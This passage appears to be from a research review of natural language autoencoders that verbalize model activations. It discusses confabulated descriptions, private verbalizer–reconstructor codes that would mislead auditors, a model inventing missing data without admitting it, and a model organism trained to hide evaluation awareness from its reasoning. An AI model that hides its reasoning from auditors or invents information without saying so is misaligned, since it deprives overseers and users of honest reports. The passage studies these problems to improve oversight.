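If accurate reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started from false ones would have to unlearn them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one run, Claude was told to make every statement false. For example, its summary of a notice for a workshop on Latin American textiles placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages.

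| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it to be true of the text. The two NLAs had almost the same final reconstruction score, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the normal NLA's claims that were plausible, to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues found a similar figure for Anthropic's released Qwen NLA, with support for 7.4% of its claims.

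Training did remove statements that were merely irrelevant. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped writing that sentence within 100 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill. False claims can survive because they vary with the text and so may help the reconstructor.

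Zhang and Turner suggest that the score was also high because Claude, even when told to write falsehoods, usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the summaries' final paragraph, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, and it reached 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8. These results seem to justify Chalnev's worry that a verbalizer could earn much of its reward by copying the recent text.

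A verbalizer and reconstructor can also score well while using words in a way that human readers would misunderstand. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. For example, if the verbalizer always swapped "guilty" and "innocent" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructed activations would not change, but a human reader would take each word to mean its opposite.

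In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

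Dingeto found clear codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and market listings, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor relied on some false wording. A second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer mostly ignored this wording but still used the true claims. Using a separate reconstructor is a stronger check than translating the descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, because a code based on meaning could survive translation. Denamganaï ran a similar check on two released NLAs and found signs of private conventions in Gemma's but not in Qwen's. Both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from close rivals, so codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

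All of these NLAs are for small or medium-sized open models. According to Zhang and Turner, the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the open-model NLAs, but 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details.

### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If the activation H and the reconstructor's guess u both have length 1, the squared error is

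‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(H·u)

Many activations could fit the same description. If μ is their average, the average error is 2 − 2(μ·u). Its minimum is 2 − 2|μ|, reached when u points in the same direction as μ. The best possible reward therefore depends only on μ.

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the expected error is 2 whatever the reconstructor guesses. If the description reveals that the direction is horizontal, it rules out half the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero. A guess of "right" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the expected error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit for the information.

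Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = aH + bε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, which the reconstructor estimates from x and the description. Suppose the true direction is right (1, 0), with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5). Right and up are then equally likely. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. If the description rules out up and down, the best estimate is about (0.80, 0), and the squared error drops to 0.04.

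The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors in predicting the noise over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, where λ = log(a²/b²)

ε̂ is the reconstructor's prediction of the noise, and λ runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). With very little noise, the activation is obvious without a description, and with too much, only the average matters, so most of the useful comparison happens at intermediate noise levels. In the four-direction example, the description "horizontal" receives about 0.69 (log 2) more reward than an empty one, which is the amount of information in ruling out half of the possibilities.

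The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models, again in percentages:

| Target model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Text properties identified | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7 | 79.7 | 97.6 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8 | 84.2 | 96.2 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
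| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3 | 77.5 | 96.0 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 95.4 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and had 36% to 50% fewer writing defects, but most of its claims still had no support. According to the argument for the new reward, recognising more information should lead to more informative descriptions, but the utility scores hardly changed. Confabulation fell instead, although the new reward doesn't penalise it directly. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that they can't attribute the improvement to the reward alone because the training runs also differed in other ways.

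Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model judge compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and its score became part of the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they used a penalty for false claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions instead. The judge also ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. Auditors most need to trust those claims, but this training doesn't reward the verbalizer for getting them right.

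### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to test this on behaviour that nobody had planted. It draws mostly on real conversations and works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
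2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30 answers, so the misleading names probably caused it.

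Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. A language model then estimated the probability of each claim from the transcript, either alone or with up to five uses of an interpretability tool. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

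| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B and with more tool use. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three researchers helped develop NLAs, so all four had strong reason to try to make the tools work.

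The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Without such a statement, the predictor has to guess the connection, which it could already do from the transcript.

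Sometimes the descriptions pointed to the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

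One defence of NLAs is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means, as in Anthropic's investigation of the answers in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from Anthropic's NLA paper to older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. The NLA's suggested cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but an NLA has to suggest less obvious hypotheses than these to be worth using.

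It is unclear whether the activations contain the missing causes. Denamganaï's tests suggest that they sometimes do. The tests ran multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, to check whether the hint changed the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on a similar test with Qwen3-8B didn't improve with more training or any of their changes to the NLA, and suggest that those activations may contain little more for the NLA to describe.

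Reconstructing activations better may not fix this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that it doesn't necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour.

### Finding something that researchers planted

Verbalizers look more useful when researchers fine-tune a secret into a model. A secret word can show up in the activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt and nothing stands out. Success with planted secrets may therefore not carry over to natural behaviour.

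Bazzani and Mossing tested a more natural case with 62 office tasks they wrote, which Qwen3-8B couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept only the cases in which the model reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the information as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts were judged to indicate fake information. But results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA.

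They also averaged activations over neighbouring tokens before describing them, so that long transcripts would take less compute to cover. Averaging helped with the invented information, which spans several tokens, as long as the averaging window was no longer than the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find, because they are strongest at the single token that opens the model's reply. The choice of layer also matters, since the NLA found six of the secret words, including "moon" and "flag", more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on.

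Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the 500 training steps, but descriptions of how the model solved maths problems got worse after the first 100, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

Evaluation awareness is a harder target when a model doesn't express it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply labels for it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When told that it was one of these models, it wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. When also told that it was not being evaluated, it wrote the symbol less than 1% of the time on every benchmark.

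The researchers then used activations from before the symbol appeared to predict whether the model would write it. All the methods came from the original model, so they had no information about the symbol's meaning. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks, and the best activation oracle setting had 0.63. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later on, reached 0.72. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of many versions. They didn't test NLAs.

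The symbol is also an imperfect label. It mostly tracked whether a question looked like an exam question. It appeared in only 5% of responses to HarmBench, a safety test, even though the original model mentioned an evaluator's intentions more often on HarmBench than on MMLU. A method that detected suspicion about a request's purpose would therefore get little credit on these labels.

### Training the target model to be readable

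Dingeto's solution is to change the target model so that an independent probe can check a verbalizer's claims. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to the target model during training. They have to predict chosen content, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text, from an activation. The loss is

L = L_language + w · L_predictors

where w sets the importance of the predictors. The target model's own weights change to keep this content easy to read. Dingeto then discards the predictors and trains new probes, because the originals might rely on quirks they developed together with the model.

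In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, new probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 after training with RECAP, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. The increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but noticeable with 512. RECAP also raised the share of a new verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared that were true from 6% to about 45%. A probe ranked the true statements above the false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

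Dingeto also tested the probe on tampered descriptions, replacing a true word with whichever false one gave the best reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would normally cause. The probe still detected the false words in the RECAP model, with an AUROC of 0.95, but did no better than chance in the other model.

RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. The developer also has to apply it during training and maintain it, because the chosen content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning. Anyone can label whether a word appeared by checking the text, but no similar labels exist for a model's intentions. Even for the chosen words, changing the activations barely affected the model's behaviour, so the model may not use this information.
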